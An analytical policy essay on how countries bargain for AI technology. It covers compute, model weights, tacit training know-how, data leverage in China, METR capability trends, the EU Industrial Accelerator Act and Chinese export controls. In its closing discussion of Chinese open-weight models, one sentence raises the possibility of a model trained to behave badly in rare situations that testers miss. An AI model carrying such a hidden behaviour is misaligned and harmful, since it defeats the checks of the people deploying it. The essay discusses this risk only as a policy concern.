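Rival suppliers helped the buyer get better terms, as they did when the railway ministry negotiated with Siemens. But a strong buyer did not guarantee success. State-owned operators also bought China's first mobile networks, and Chinese manufacturers won only 3% of that market.

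The local partner's ownership share seems to have mattered least, although host governments cared enough about it to write it into law. Hua Hong owned more than two-thirds of its venture with NEC and learned little, while Huawei owned no part of Shanghai Bell. Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions properly, especially as eight of them involve China.

### What each input teaches

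*China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, names hardware, talent, data and capital as the inputs to AI. It found that US export controls hit hardware hardest. Capital is the input that a rich host country can most easily supply itself. US investors took part in 17% of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, but most of the industry's funding was Chinese. MERICS expected the loss of foreign research and software communities to hurt China far more than the loss of foreign investors.

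Compute differs from the technology in the older bargains because a country that wants to keep up has to go on buying it. The seller's government therefore gets a new chance to set conditions every year. In principle, the buyer does too, and could make each order depend on more training for local engineers, much as the railway ministry refused to pay for trains if the technology transfer failed. That threat works only if the buyer can buy elsewhere, and nearly all the alternatives to Nvidia are American too.

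Model weights are a file, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. If a developer gave a frontier model's weights to a host country with enough compute, local engineers could run the model within days and retrain it on local data within weeks. They would have completed the first step of domestic capability and part of the second much faster than any carmaker did.

The weights would help them much less with the third step. A blueprint records what the designer chose, even if it leaves out the reasons, which was the problem at Changchun. Weights are up to trillions of numbers produced by training, and hardly any of them correspond to a choice an engineer made. To train the next model, they would need to know about the data, the order of the training stages and the experiments that failed, none of which is in the file.

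A developer can never take back weights it has given away, but old weights lose value so quickly that it may lose little by sharing them. In August 2025, the month it launched GPT-5, OpenAI published the weights of a model that scored ten points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. Host countries should expect to be offered weaker models like this one, just as Chinese carmakers should have expected to be offered engines from the previous decade.

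Training know-how is mostly tacit, and it moves when people change jobs, as the careers of Microsoft's former researchers in Beijing show. Companies guard it closely. METR, an American research group that measures what AI systems can do, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

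This also suggests that some of the know-how is secret rather than tacit, since it could be written down and then removed from the report. A host country could therefore ask for it in a contract, which would not work for a machinist's feel for a worn tool. But the developer would have strong reasons to refuse, and the host would struggle to tell whether it had received everything.

### Data as a bargaining tool

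Data is the one input that a foreign company may need from the host country and cannot easily get elsewhere. Developers everywhere can read most of the public web, so ordinary text gives a government little leverage. Data from inside the country, such as hospital records or video of its roads, gives it more.

Tesla is the best example. It announced in May 2021 that it had set up a data centre in China and would store all data from cars sold on the mainland there. 林 (2026), in *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？*, a Tencent news report, writes that many observers saw the centre as preparation for bringing Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software, to China.

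Approval still took years. Tesla launched a weaker version in February 2025 but soon had to suspend it. On 4 December 2026 the company announced an upgrade that can handle city streets under a driver's supervision, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). It is called Tesla Assisted Driving because regulators asked the company to rename it.

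China gained control over where the data is kept, and while Tesla waited, BYD and brands backed by Huawei extended their driver assistance to city streets. Tesla's sales in China fell 15% in the first ten months of 2026, while sales of all electric cars there fell 4.7%. The missing software may explain part of that difference, though Tesla also faced more competition on price and models. It is also unclear how much of the wait was due to data rules rather than safety concerns. There is no sign that Tesla had to share its software or training methods, so data gave China leverage but not much technology.

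If recordings from Chinese roads cannot leave China, a company that wants to train AI on them needs computers and engineers there. The engineers might later move to local firms, as engineers did in the car industry. But US limits on advanced chips for China work against this by making it harder to train AI there.

Apple's case depended less on data than on which models the government would allow. Its AI features, Apple Intelligence, reached users elsewhere in 2024, but Chinese users had to wait for approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, as Begeek's *Apple débloque enfin son IA en Chine avec Alibaba et Baidu* (2026) explains. In other countries OpenAI's ChatGPT handles the harder requests, but China blocks it, so Apple needed a Chinese model.

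The regulator registered Apple Intelligence for public use in July 2026, with support from Alibaba and Baidu, according to *Apple Intelligence Registered for Public Use in China* (iClarified, 2026). Apple had still not launched it in mainland China by mid-October, when *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) reported that Alibaba's models had clearance.

The effect is closest to a local-content rule, with a Chinese model in place of Chinese car parts. Alibaba gains a very large customer and will probably learn from serving Apple, but Apple does not have to teach Alibaba anything. The rule works because Alibaba's models are good enough for Apple to want. If a country without such a company made the same demand, Apple might leave the features out.

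### How quickly a model falls behind

METR measures AI progress using time horizons. Researchers give AI systems tasks, mainly in software, and record how long skilled people need to complete each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. This length measures how hard the task is, not how long the AI works on it.

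Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, a model that stays the same for t months will fall behind by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year and about a hundredfold in two. Public models in November 2026 had horizons of up to 27 hours, or about three days' work. A host country that received such a model and never updated it would still be limited to about three days' work a year later, when the best models could do about 270 hours' work, or nearly seven working weeks.

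Trains change far more slowly than AI models. According to Chen and Tang, the train design that China obtained from Siemens in 2005 was for 320 km/h. The train that Chinese firms launched to their own standards ten years later ran at 350 km/h, only 9% faster. A railway that kept the Siemens design for those ten years would still have had a good train, and its engineers would have had time to work out why the design worked. Engineers who receive an AI model have only a few months before its owner has a much better one.

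The comparison is rough, because a model that can do tasks ten times as long is not ten times as useful, just as a train's speed is only part of its value. An old model also doesn't get worse, so a tax office that only needs to sort letters could use the same one for years. The tenfold gap matters most to a country that wants to compete with the leading developers or protect its networks from attackers who have newer models.

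The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change would put the one-year gap between roughly 8-fold and 13-fold. An error that shifted every model's horizon by the same factor would not affect the gap, because it compares one model with another.

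It is less clear that the trend applies to everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly than the trend predicts. On that evidence, a frozen model's value for ordinary work would fall less than tenfold a year.

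AI also seems to be improving more slowly at work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding problems, but judgement is harder to score. The tenfold figure is therefore probably about right for software and too high for much other work.

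### When AI speeds up AI research

The gap could also widen because the companies with the best models use them to build the next ones. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, using internal performance data, computing records, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main result, which is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

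The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. That may mean other companies have sped up less, or that Anthropic's tests make its own models look better than they are.

Suppose that a developer is four months behind the leader, and the leader then doubles its pace while the follower's stays the same. A year later, the leader has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower 12. The follower is now where the leader was eight months earlier, so its lag has doubled even though it has not slowed down.

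Chinese developers have not fallen behind in this way so far, but the public record may not show the effect yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's study, points out that someone looking only at public models could conclude that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders cannot download, distill or study those models, so they cannot use them to catch up in the usual ways.

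Followers can also use AI, including open-weight models, to speed up their own research, which would reduce the lag in the example. But compute may limit everyone. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent such a speed-up, but that compute could still become a bottleneck later. If it does, the companies with the most chips would keep an advantage, and few of them are in countries seeking AI through a bargain.

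### Whether a bargain is needed at all

Fast progress also supports the opposite conclusion, that a host country needs no bargain because it can wait. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best models by an average of four months. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that models can handle grows by a factor of about 2.2 in that time, so a country that downloads each new open-weight model would have systems that can handle tasks about half as long as the best ones. A country that bargained for a frontier model and never updated it would be ahead of the free alternative for only about four months. After a year, free models could handle tasks several times longer than the negotiated model.

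Railways could never get a better design for free by waiting four months, as is possible in AI. Imitation is also cheap in AI, as the Chinese developers showed. MERICS cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who argues that China itself would benefit from keeping information flowing freely across borders, because AI has so many uses.

The older cases also partly support this view. Huawei and BYD became leaders without a foreign partner, and the carmakers that had partners learned mostly outside their joint ventures. But Huawei and BYD had skilled engineers and a large home market. A country gains little from downloading a model if it lacks people who can run and adapt it.

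The argument is strongest for models and weakest for compute. Anyone can copy a file, but running it for millions of people takes chips, which are not free. The supply of free models also depends on companies continuing to publish them. Chinese developers do so partly to win users, and a company that became the leader might find it more profitable to stop. China's government could also restrict publication, as the US government restricts chip exports.

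The four-month figure is also an average on broad tests. On secret or longer tests the lag was six to eight months, or a factor of about three to five by the same trend. A hospital can accept that lag, but a government worried about cyberattacks may not be able to.

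## Policy choices for countries seeking AI technology and countries holding it

Governments can download good AI models for free, so host countries with something to offer, such as customers, cheap electricity or capital, should use most of their bargaining power to get what they can't download, namely chips and experienced engineers. Source countries have to decide what to hold back and for how long. China now faces both decisions because other countries want its batteries, electric cars and AI models.

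### What a host country should ask for

People who changed jobs spread much of the knowledge in the car industry and in Chinese AI, so research posts for local staff are probably the most valuable thing to ask for. The work these staff do matters more than their number. NEC trained each Chinese engineer in one narrow task, and years later the plant still could not run its process without help from Japan. A government should ask for places on the teams that prepare data, train models and run large clusters of chips, and refuse terms that stop those people from joining a local company afterwards. A target for the number of people trained is a poor substitute, because a short course on using a chatbot counts as much as a year on a training team.

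China's railway ministry refused to pay for trains unless its factories had absorbed the technology, and a similar test would be easier to run for AI. The host could hold back part of the payment until local staff, working without the developer's engineers, have trained a model that reaches an agreed score. The test problems would have to be secret, since a model can score well on published ones if they were in its training data. The developer would then have a reason to send good teachers. It would probably still refuse to teach its newest methods, so the agreed score should be one that a team can reach with slightly older ones.

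Having a data centre in the country does not give local researchers any right to use it. The companies that run the Gulf campuses, for example, decide whom to serve. A host could ask them to reserve a share of the computing time for universities and local firms, and even a small share would matter. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would power roughly 64,000 chips, and 5% of those is 3,200. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 weaker chips and reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run. With 3,200 of those weaker chips, the same run would take about 36 days, and newer chips would need less time.

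The contract should promise the host country a share of the operator's capacity instead of a fixed number of chips. A fixed number would soon fall behind what everyone else has, while a share keeps its value as long as the operator keeps buying chips, which it must do to serve its own customers. The host would also need to agree this with the US government, because US licences can restrict who uses the chips.

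Governments that run hospitals or tax offices on a foreign model may also worry about losing access to it. The Shanghai aircraft factory had no product once Boeing ended the MD-90, whereas Hygon could keep developing processors after AMD stopped helping, because it already had the design. The right to run a model's weights locally would similarly let a government keep using the model if the developer ended the service. Developers fear theft, so they might prefer to leave a copy of the weights with a neutral third party that releases it only if the service ends.

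That right has limited value, because free models would overtake a frozen one within months. A government should pay for the right only if it covers each new version, or if the model does something that free ones cannot, perhaps because the developer trained it on the country's own records. For most other purposes, a free model that is already installed and tested is a good enough backup.

Several countries could also buy together. The railway ministry got good terms because it was the only buyer and had four sellers to choose from. Few governments can be the only buyer of anything in AI, but a group of them would be a large customer for models and cloud services. American companies compete with one another in those markets, and free Chinese models limit what anyone can charge. Joint buying would help much less with advanced chips, because nearly all of them come from Nvidia, which has more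 orders than it can fill.

A joint buyer could also insist on open technical standards. Huawei and ZTE broke into the market for telephone switches because all the exchanges used one open standard, but a closed link in the GSM system later kept their base stations out. For AI, governments could require software that runs on more than one maker's chips, and applications that can move from one company's model to another's. Officials can check this by trying the change themselves.

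Universities are the only item on the list that needs no foreign agreement. In the Chinese rail study, firms outside the rail industry gained from imported technology mainly in cities where universities had already worked in related fields. The first gigawatt of data centre capacity in Abu Dhabi will cost about $30 billion, and 1% of that would pay for 1,000 doctoral students for five years if each costs $60,000 a year. The graduates would also need somewhere to work. India's public laboratory designed an excellent telephone switch, but little came of it because the companies that made it employed no researchers. Without research jobs and computers at home, many of the 1,000 students would move abroad.

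A country with little to offer foreign companies should first seek help for its universities, because it needs people who can learn from whatever else it requests.

### Europe's conditions for Chinese factories

The European Union (EU) is considering a market-access bargain in which Chinese companies hold the technology. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Industrial Accelerator Act on 4 March 2026. Most of the act concerns public purchasing and faster permits, but one chapter sets conditions for foreign investors. The Commission justifies these conditions by arguing that foreign investments often bring no technology, jobs or orders for local suppliers, while China has over 80% of the world's capacity to make batteries and solar panels.

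The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would set conditions on investments of more than €100 million in batteries, electric cars, solar technology and critical raw materials. The conditions would apply only if the investor's home country has more than 40% of the world's manufacturing capacity in that sector. The proposal does not name China, but few other countries could pass that threshold. An investor that would own 30% or more of a European business would need approval, which would require meeting at least four of six conditions, including a compulsory one on workers.

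| Condition | What the investor must do | Nearest evidence from China |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Hold no more than 49% | Hua Hong owned over two-thirds of its venture with NEC and learned little |
| Joint venture | Share the business with an EU partner that takes part in management and technology transfer | About a tenth of the car partners' quality gains |
| Licensing | License patents and know-how to the European business, and share ownership of joint inventions | Very few patent deals from car ventures, but detailed contracts worked for trains |
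| Research | Spend 1% of the business's yearly revenue on research in the EU | Huawei spent 10–15% of its sales |
| Workers | Employ at least 50% EU workers, including engineers and managers, and train them | Job changes explained about a third of what car partners learned |
| Suppliers | Publish a plan and try to buy 30% of inputs in the EU | Shared suppliers explained about a seventh |

An investor must meet the condition on workers and any three of the other five. Judging by the car industry, the condition on workers is the right one to make compulsory. The two ownership conditions have the least support, yet an investor that accepts both needs to meet only one more optional condition. Of the ten possible combinations, four involve no licensing, and one of those four also involves no joint venture.

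A Chinese company that wants to own its whole factory cannot meet either ownership condition, so it would have to meet the other four. One of these, the licensing condition, would require it to give up very little, because it could license its know-how to its own European subsidiary and so keep it inside the company. European engineers and suppliers would have to learn the know-how through their work, as Chinese ones did from Tesla in Shanghai. The evidence suggests that this can work well, but the licence would not contribute to it.

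The research condition is also weak, because it requires little spending. A business with €2 billion in revenue would owe €20 million a year, and the investor's obligation is proportional to its share of control, so an investor with 49% would owe about €10 million. None of the six conditions requires the European side to show at the end that it has gained a new capability. A factory could meet all six while its staff spent twenty years making battery cells to a Chinese recipe.

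The act has become stricter in Parliament, while governments have loosened it. In September, the three members preparing Parliament's position presented their changes, which include a threshold of 50% for European and low-carbon products in strategic sectors by 2036 and a demand that Europe open its market only to countries that open theirs (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026, *Presenting the draft report on the Industrial Accelerating Act*). They also went further than the Commission on investment. Their changes would close the EU to Chinese investment in the sectors that China dominates, according to Euronews' *European Parliament's report tightens EU investment conditions as China negotiations heat up* (2026).

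Closing the market would mean giving up the chance to trade access for technology. China's car industry learned a great deal from foreign firms through hiring and shared suppliers, which could not have happened if those firms had stayed away. European carmakers could still buy Chinese technology, as Volkswagen did from Xpeng, but smaller suppliers and their engineers would have fewer chances to work with it.

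EU industry ministers debated the act on 3 December (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)*, 2026). The target date for an agreement is the end of 2026, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Ireland chairs the ministers' talks until then and has written several compromise texts. The main dispute is about which countries outside the EU should count as partners. France wants products "made in Europe", while Germany and the Czech Republic prefer "made with Europe", which would let in suppliers from countries such as South Korea. *Česko podpořilo otevřenější pravidla pro evropský průmysl. Prosazuje značku „Made with Europe“* (Májek, 2026) reports that ministers disagree over some countries partly because they fear technology will leak through them. Once the ministers agree, they must still negotiate a final text with Parliament before the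 act can become law.

According to *‘Partner origin’ category in Industrial Accelerator Act proposed* (Kroet, 2026), an August version would also have further limited the Commission's powers over investment decisions. This may matter more than the dispute over partners. In the Commission's text, national authorities approve investments, but the Commission can take over a case worth more than €1 billion. Without a strong Commission, 27 governments would compete for the same factories, and each would be tempted to interpret the conditions leniently. Chinese cities did this when they tried to attract foreign carmakers, while the railway ministry, which nobody could undercut, got much better terms.

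Chinese organisations object to the EU's Industrial Accelerator Act. *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (刘, 2026) reports that the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade considers the act inconsistent with WTO rules, commitments on trade in services and investment protection. The council's spokesperson was also criticising a planned revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, and the complaint about services fits that law better because the Industrial Accelerator Act's investment chapter exempts services. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents more than 1,000 Chinese-owned businesses, objected to the investment conditions and to legal uncertainty, according to *EU's Industrial Accelerator Act risks 'counterproductive effects'* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

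The EU's position is awkward because it brought a WTO complaint against China's technology-transfer rules in 2018. But the EU never made a promise like the one in China's accession terms, so China's legal case is probably weaker than the EU's was. The condition on suppliers is the most open to challenge, since WTO investment rules forbid governments to require local content. That may be why the Commission's text asks investors only to "endeavour" to buy 30% of their inputs locally.

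Europe has several advantages that China lacked in the 1980s. Its engineers already know how to make cars, and many have worked on batteries. The conditions are public, and a company can challenge a refusal in court, which is better than unwritten pressure from an official who controls a permit. The purchasing rules give Chinese carmakers another reason to build factories in Europe. According to Medinilla and Gomà, in *What place for trade partners in the EU's Industrial Accelerator Act?*, those rules would cover more than 80% of the EU market for electric cars, compared with less than 10% for steel, cement and aluminium.

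The same two researchers warn that the act could deter investment in alternative suppliers and sideline developing countries that want to build the same industries. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Industrial Accelerator Act Puts Pedal to the Metal* calls the act a clear shift in the bloc's industrial policy and predicts direct effects on American firms. Others would rather admit Chinese carmakers on conditions than keep them out with tariffs. Yang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) build such a strategy around the act in *From Tariffs to Conditional Integration*.

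Beijing could also block exports of the technology. It restricted some methods for making battery materials in 2025 and proposed export controls on 12 solar technologies in October 2026. A Chinese company denied an export licence could not license its know-how to a European business. If it wanted to own the whole factory, it could therefore meet only three conditions, and the authorities would have to reject it. It could still enter as a minority partner in a joint venture, the arrangement with the least evidence to support it.

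The act allows the Commission to add sectors later, but it excludes digital technologies, AI, quantum technologies and semiconductors. Those exclusions are understandable, because almost every supplier of advanced AI chips is American and Europe would have little leverage to demand their know-how. In batteries, by contrast, Europe can turn to South Korean firms if Chinese ones refuse its terms.

### What a source country should hold back

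Choi and colleagues' model implies that an American ban on new joint ventures in China would have paid off in 1999 but would have cost the United States more than it gained in 2025, because the gap between the two countries' firms had shrunk. The acceptance formula from the first section shows why, once it includes the losses that the signing firm ignores. Let E be what a new rival would cost other firms in the source country. Holding the technology back benefits the country if

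(p − q) × (L + E) > V

In the earlier example, V was $2 billion, L was $6 billion and E was $20 billion, and signing the deal raised the chance of a strong rival from 40% to 50%. A ban would have avoided an expected loss of $2.6 billion and left the country $0.6 billion better off. Now suppose the rival has almost caught up and has a 45% chance of succeeding without the deal. A ban would avoid an expected loss of only $1.3 billion and leave the country $0.7 billion worse off. The rival is at least as dangerous as before, but a ban does less to reduce its chance of success.

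By this reasoning, the United States and its allies have the best case for controlling chipmaking machines and the know-how to use them. Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia, and China has no close substitute for the most advanced lithography machines, so q is low. Finished chips are a separate problem, since customers do not learn to make them by buying them. Restricting models that are already public would protect very little, because the gap is only a few months and other developers can supply something similar.

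Unreleased models and training methods are more like chipmaking. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that the lead inside the best companies is larger than the public record shows, and may be growing. Protecting those methods from theft probably does more for a source country than restricting what its companies sell. But security good enough to stop a government's spies is expensive, and a company's rivals may not spend as much on it.

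The value of an export control depends on the technology gap between the two sides, so a government should measure that gap regularly and reconsider the control when the gap closes. Controls also encourage the other side to develop its own version of the technology. Huawei's memory shortage may start to ease by 2028, which would be a good time to review the rules on finished chips.

Screening outbound investment (investment abroad by a country's own firms and funds) covers some deals that export controls miss. A US rule in force since January 2025 requires investors to report some investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies to the Treasury, and bans others. The rule covers joint ventures as well as share purchases. For AI, the ban applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the reporting requirement starts at 10^23. Stricter rules apply to military and surveillance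 uses. Congress put outbound screening into law in December 2025 and told the Treasury to write new rules.

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. On that measure alone, an American fund could have invested in DeepSeek as long as it notified the Treasury. But Chinese investors supplied most of the funding for China's AI companies, including DeepSeek, so American money matters less than it may seem. The better argument for screening is that a company entering a venture ignores the harm to others in its home country, and a review requires someone to consider that harm.

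A review also lets a government impose charges instead of a ban. In Choi and colleagues' model, making the leading firms compensate other American firms produced a better result than forbidding ventures. The US government's 25% tariff on H200 chips bound for China is somewhat similar, but the money goes to the government instead of the AI developers who compete with Nvidia's Chinese customers, and the rate isn't based on an estimate of the harm.

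A single country's controls achieve little if another country sells the same thing. In the railway tenders, Siemens and Kawasaki both signed partly because they feared that a competitor would. If the German, French, Japanese and Canadian governments had agreed on minimum terms, such as a longer delay before handing over designs, the ministry could not have played their companies off against each other. In the example above, if all the suppliers hold back and this cuts q to 10%, the same refusal avoids a loss of 0.4 × 26 = 10.4 instead of 2.6.

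Common positions work best when there are few suppliers, so they suit lithography but not language models. They are also hard to maintain, because the costs and benefits fall on different countries. When the Netherlands stops ASML from selling a machine to China, a Dutch company loses the order, while much of the benefit goes to American chip designers and AI developers. Allies are more likely to stay in if they get something in return, such as easier access to American chips.

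A source country loses very little from some kinds of openness. Publishing the weights of an older model, for example, gives away little and attracts users. Foreign students and laboratories abroad also bring it ideas and people. Most leading Chinese researchers in America have stayed there, and American developers use methods that Chinese engineers published. A country that restricts these exchanges to protect its lead could lose some of the people who created that lead.

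### China as a holder of technology

Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Chinese engineers founded the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. The Chinese government reviewed the purchase and, in April 2026, ordered the companies to undo it. Manus was still subject to Chinese control after the move because its founders were Chinese and had done much of the early work in China.

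The order treated a start-up's engineers and software as national technology that a foreign buyer could not have, much as the US government treats advanced chips. Its effect on the knowledge itself is harder to judge, because the parties can return the shares and the money, but Meta's engineers will remember whatever they learned in the meantime. The order probably matters more to future Chinese founders, who now have less hope of selling to an American company and more reason to start their businesses abroad.

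On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export control list. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of the 40 concern AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The banned ones include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

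For most companies, what matters is whether they hand over a model or offer it online. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposals cover deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not access through an API, the link through which other companies' software uses a model. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster as saying that websites and phone apps are also exempt, and that companies releasing open-source models would get licences automatically. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases by 22 October.

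This line is based on how much a foreign customer can learn, since only someone with the weights can study and retrain the model. China would therefore earn money from its models abroad while keeping more of the technology at home, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic already sell their best models. In the 1990s, Chinese officials complained that multinationals kept their key technology to themselves.

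Officials asked for comments by 15 November and planned to publish a final version afterwards. Companies have already had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) quotes a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin who says that a control is usually not a ban. It also cites a lawyer who expects the registration rules to cover cross-border investments and takeovers, in which case the government would learn of a deal like Meta's before it closed.

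Countries that rely on free Chinese models should pay attention to the automatic licence. It burdens developers little as long as the government grants it, but it lets the government stop a release if it changes its mind. If releases suddenly stopped, foreign users would have only the models they had already downloaded, which would slowly fall behind. American open-weight models are a weaker alternative for now, since the best of them trails the best Chinese one.

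American companies, including Airbnb and the company behind the coding tool Cursor, also use Chinese open-weight models. The US government therefore has to decide whether to restrict models from a rival country, either in sensitive work such as defence or across the whole economy.

The case for banning Chinese models in sensitive places is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to behave badly in rare situations that testers might miss. The case is weaker for ordinary companies. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers sends nothing to China, unlike one that uses a Chinese online service. It can also switch models if the software around the model is well designed. Switching would be harder for a company that has retrained a Chinese model and built its product on it, as Cursor's maker has, than for one that uses a model to answer customers' questions.

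American companies chose these models because they are cheap, good and easy to adapt. A rule that removes them before a comparable American model exists would raise costs for firms that comply, while their foreign competitors kept using them. Public support for American open models would help supply that alternative. It would also help host countries, which could then choose between free models from two rival suppliers and would depend less on either government's permission.
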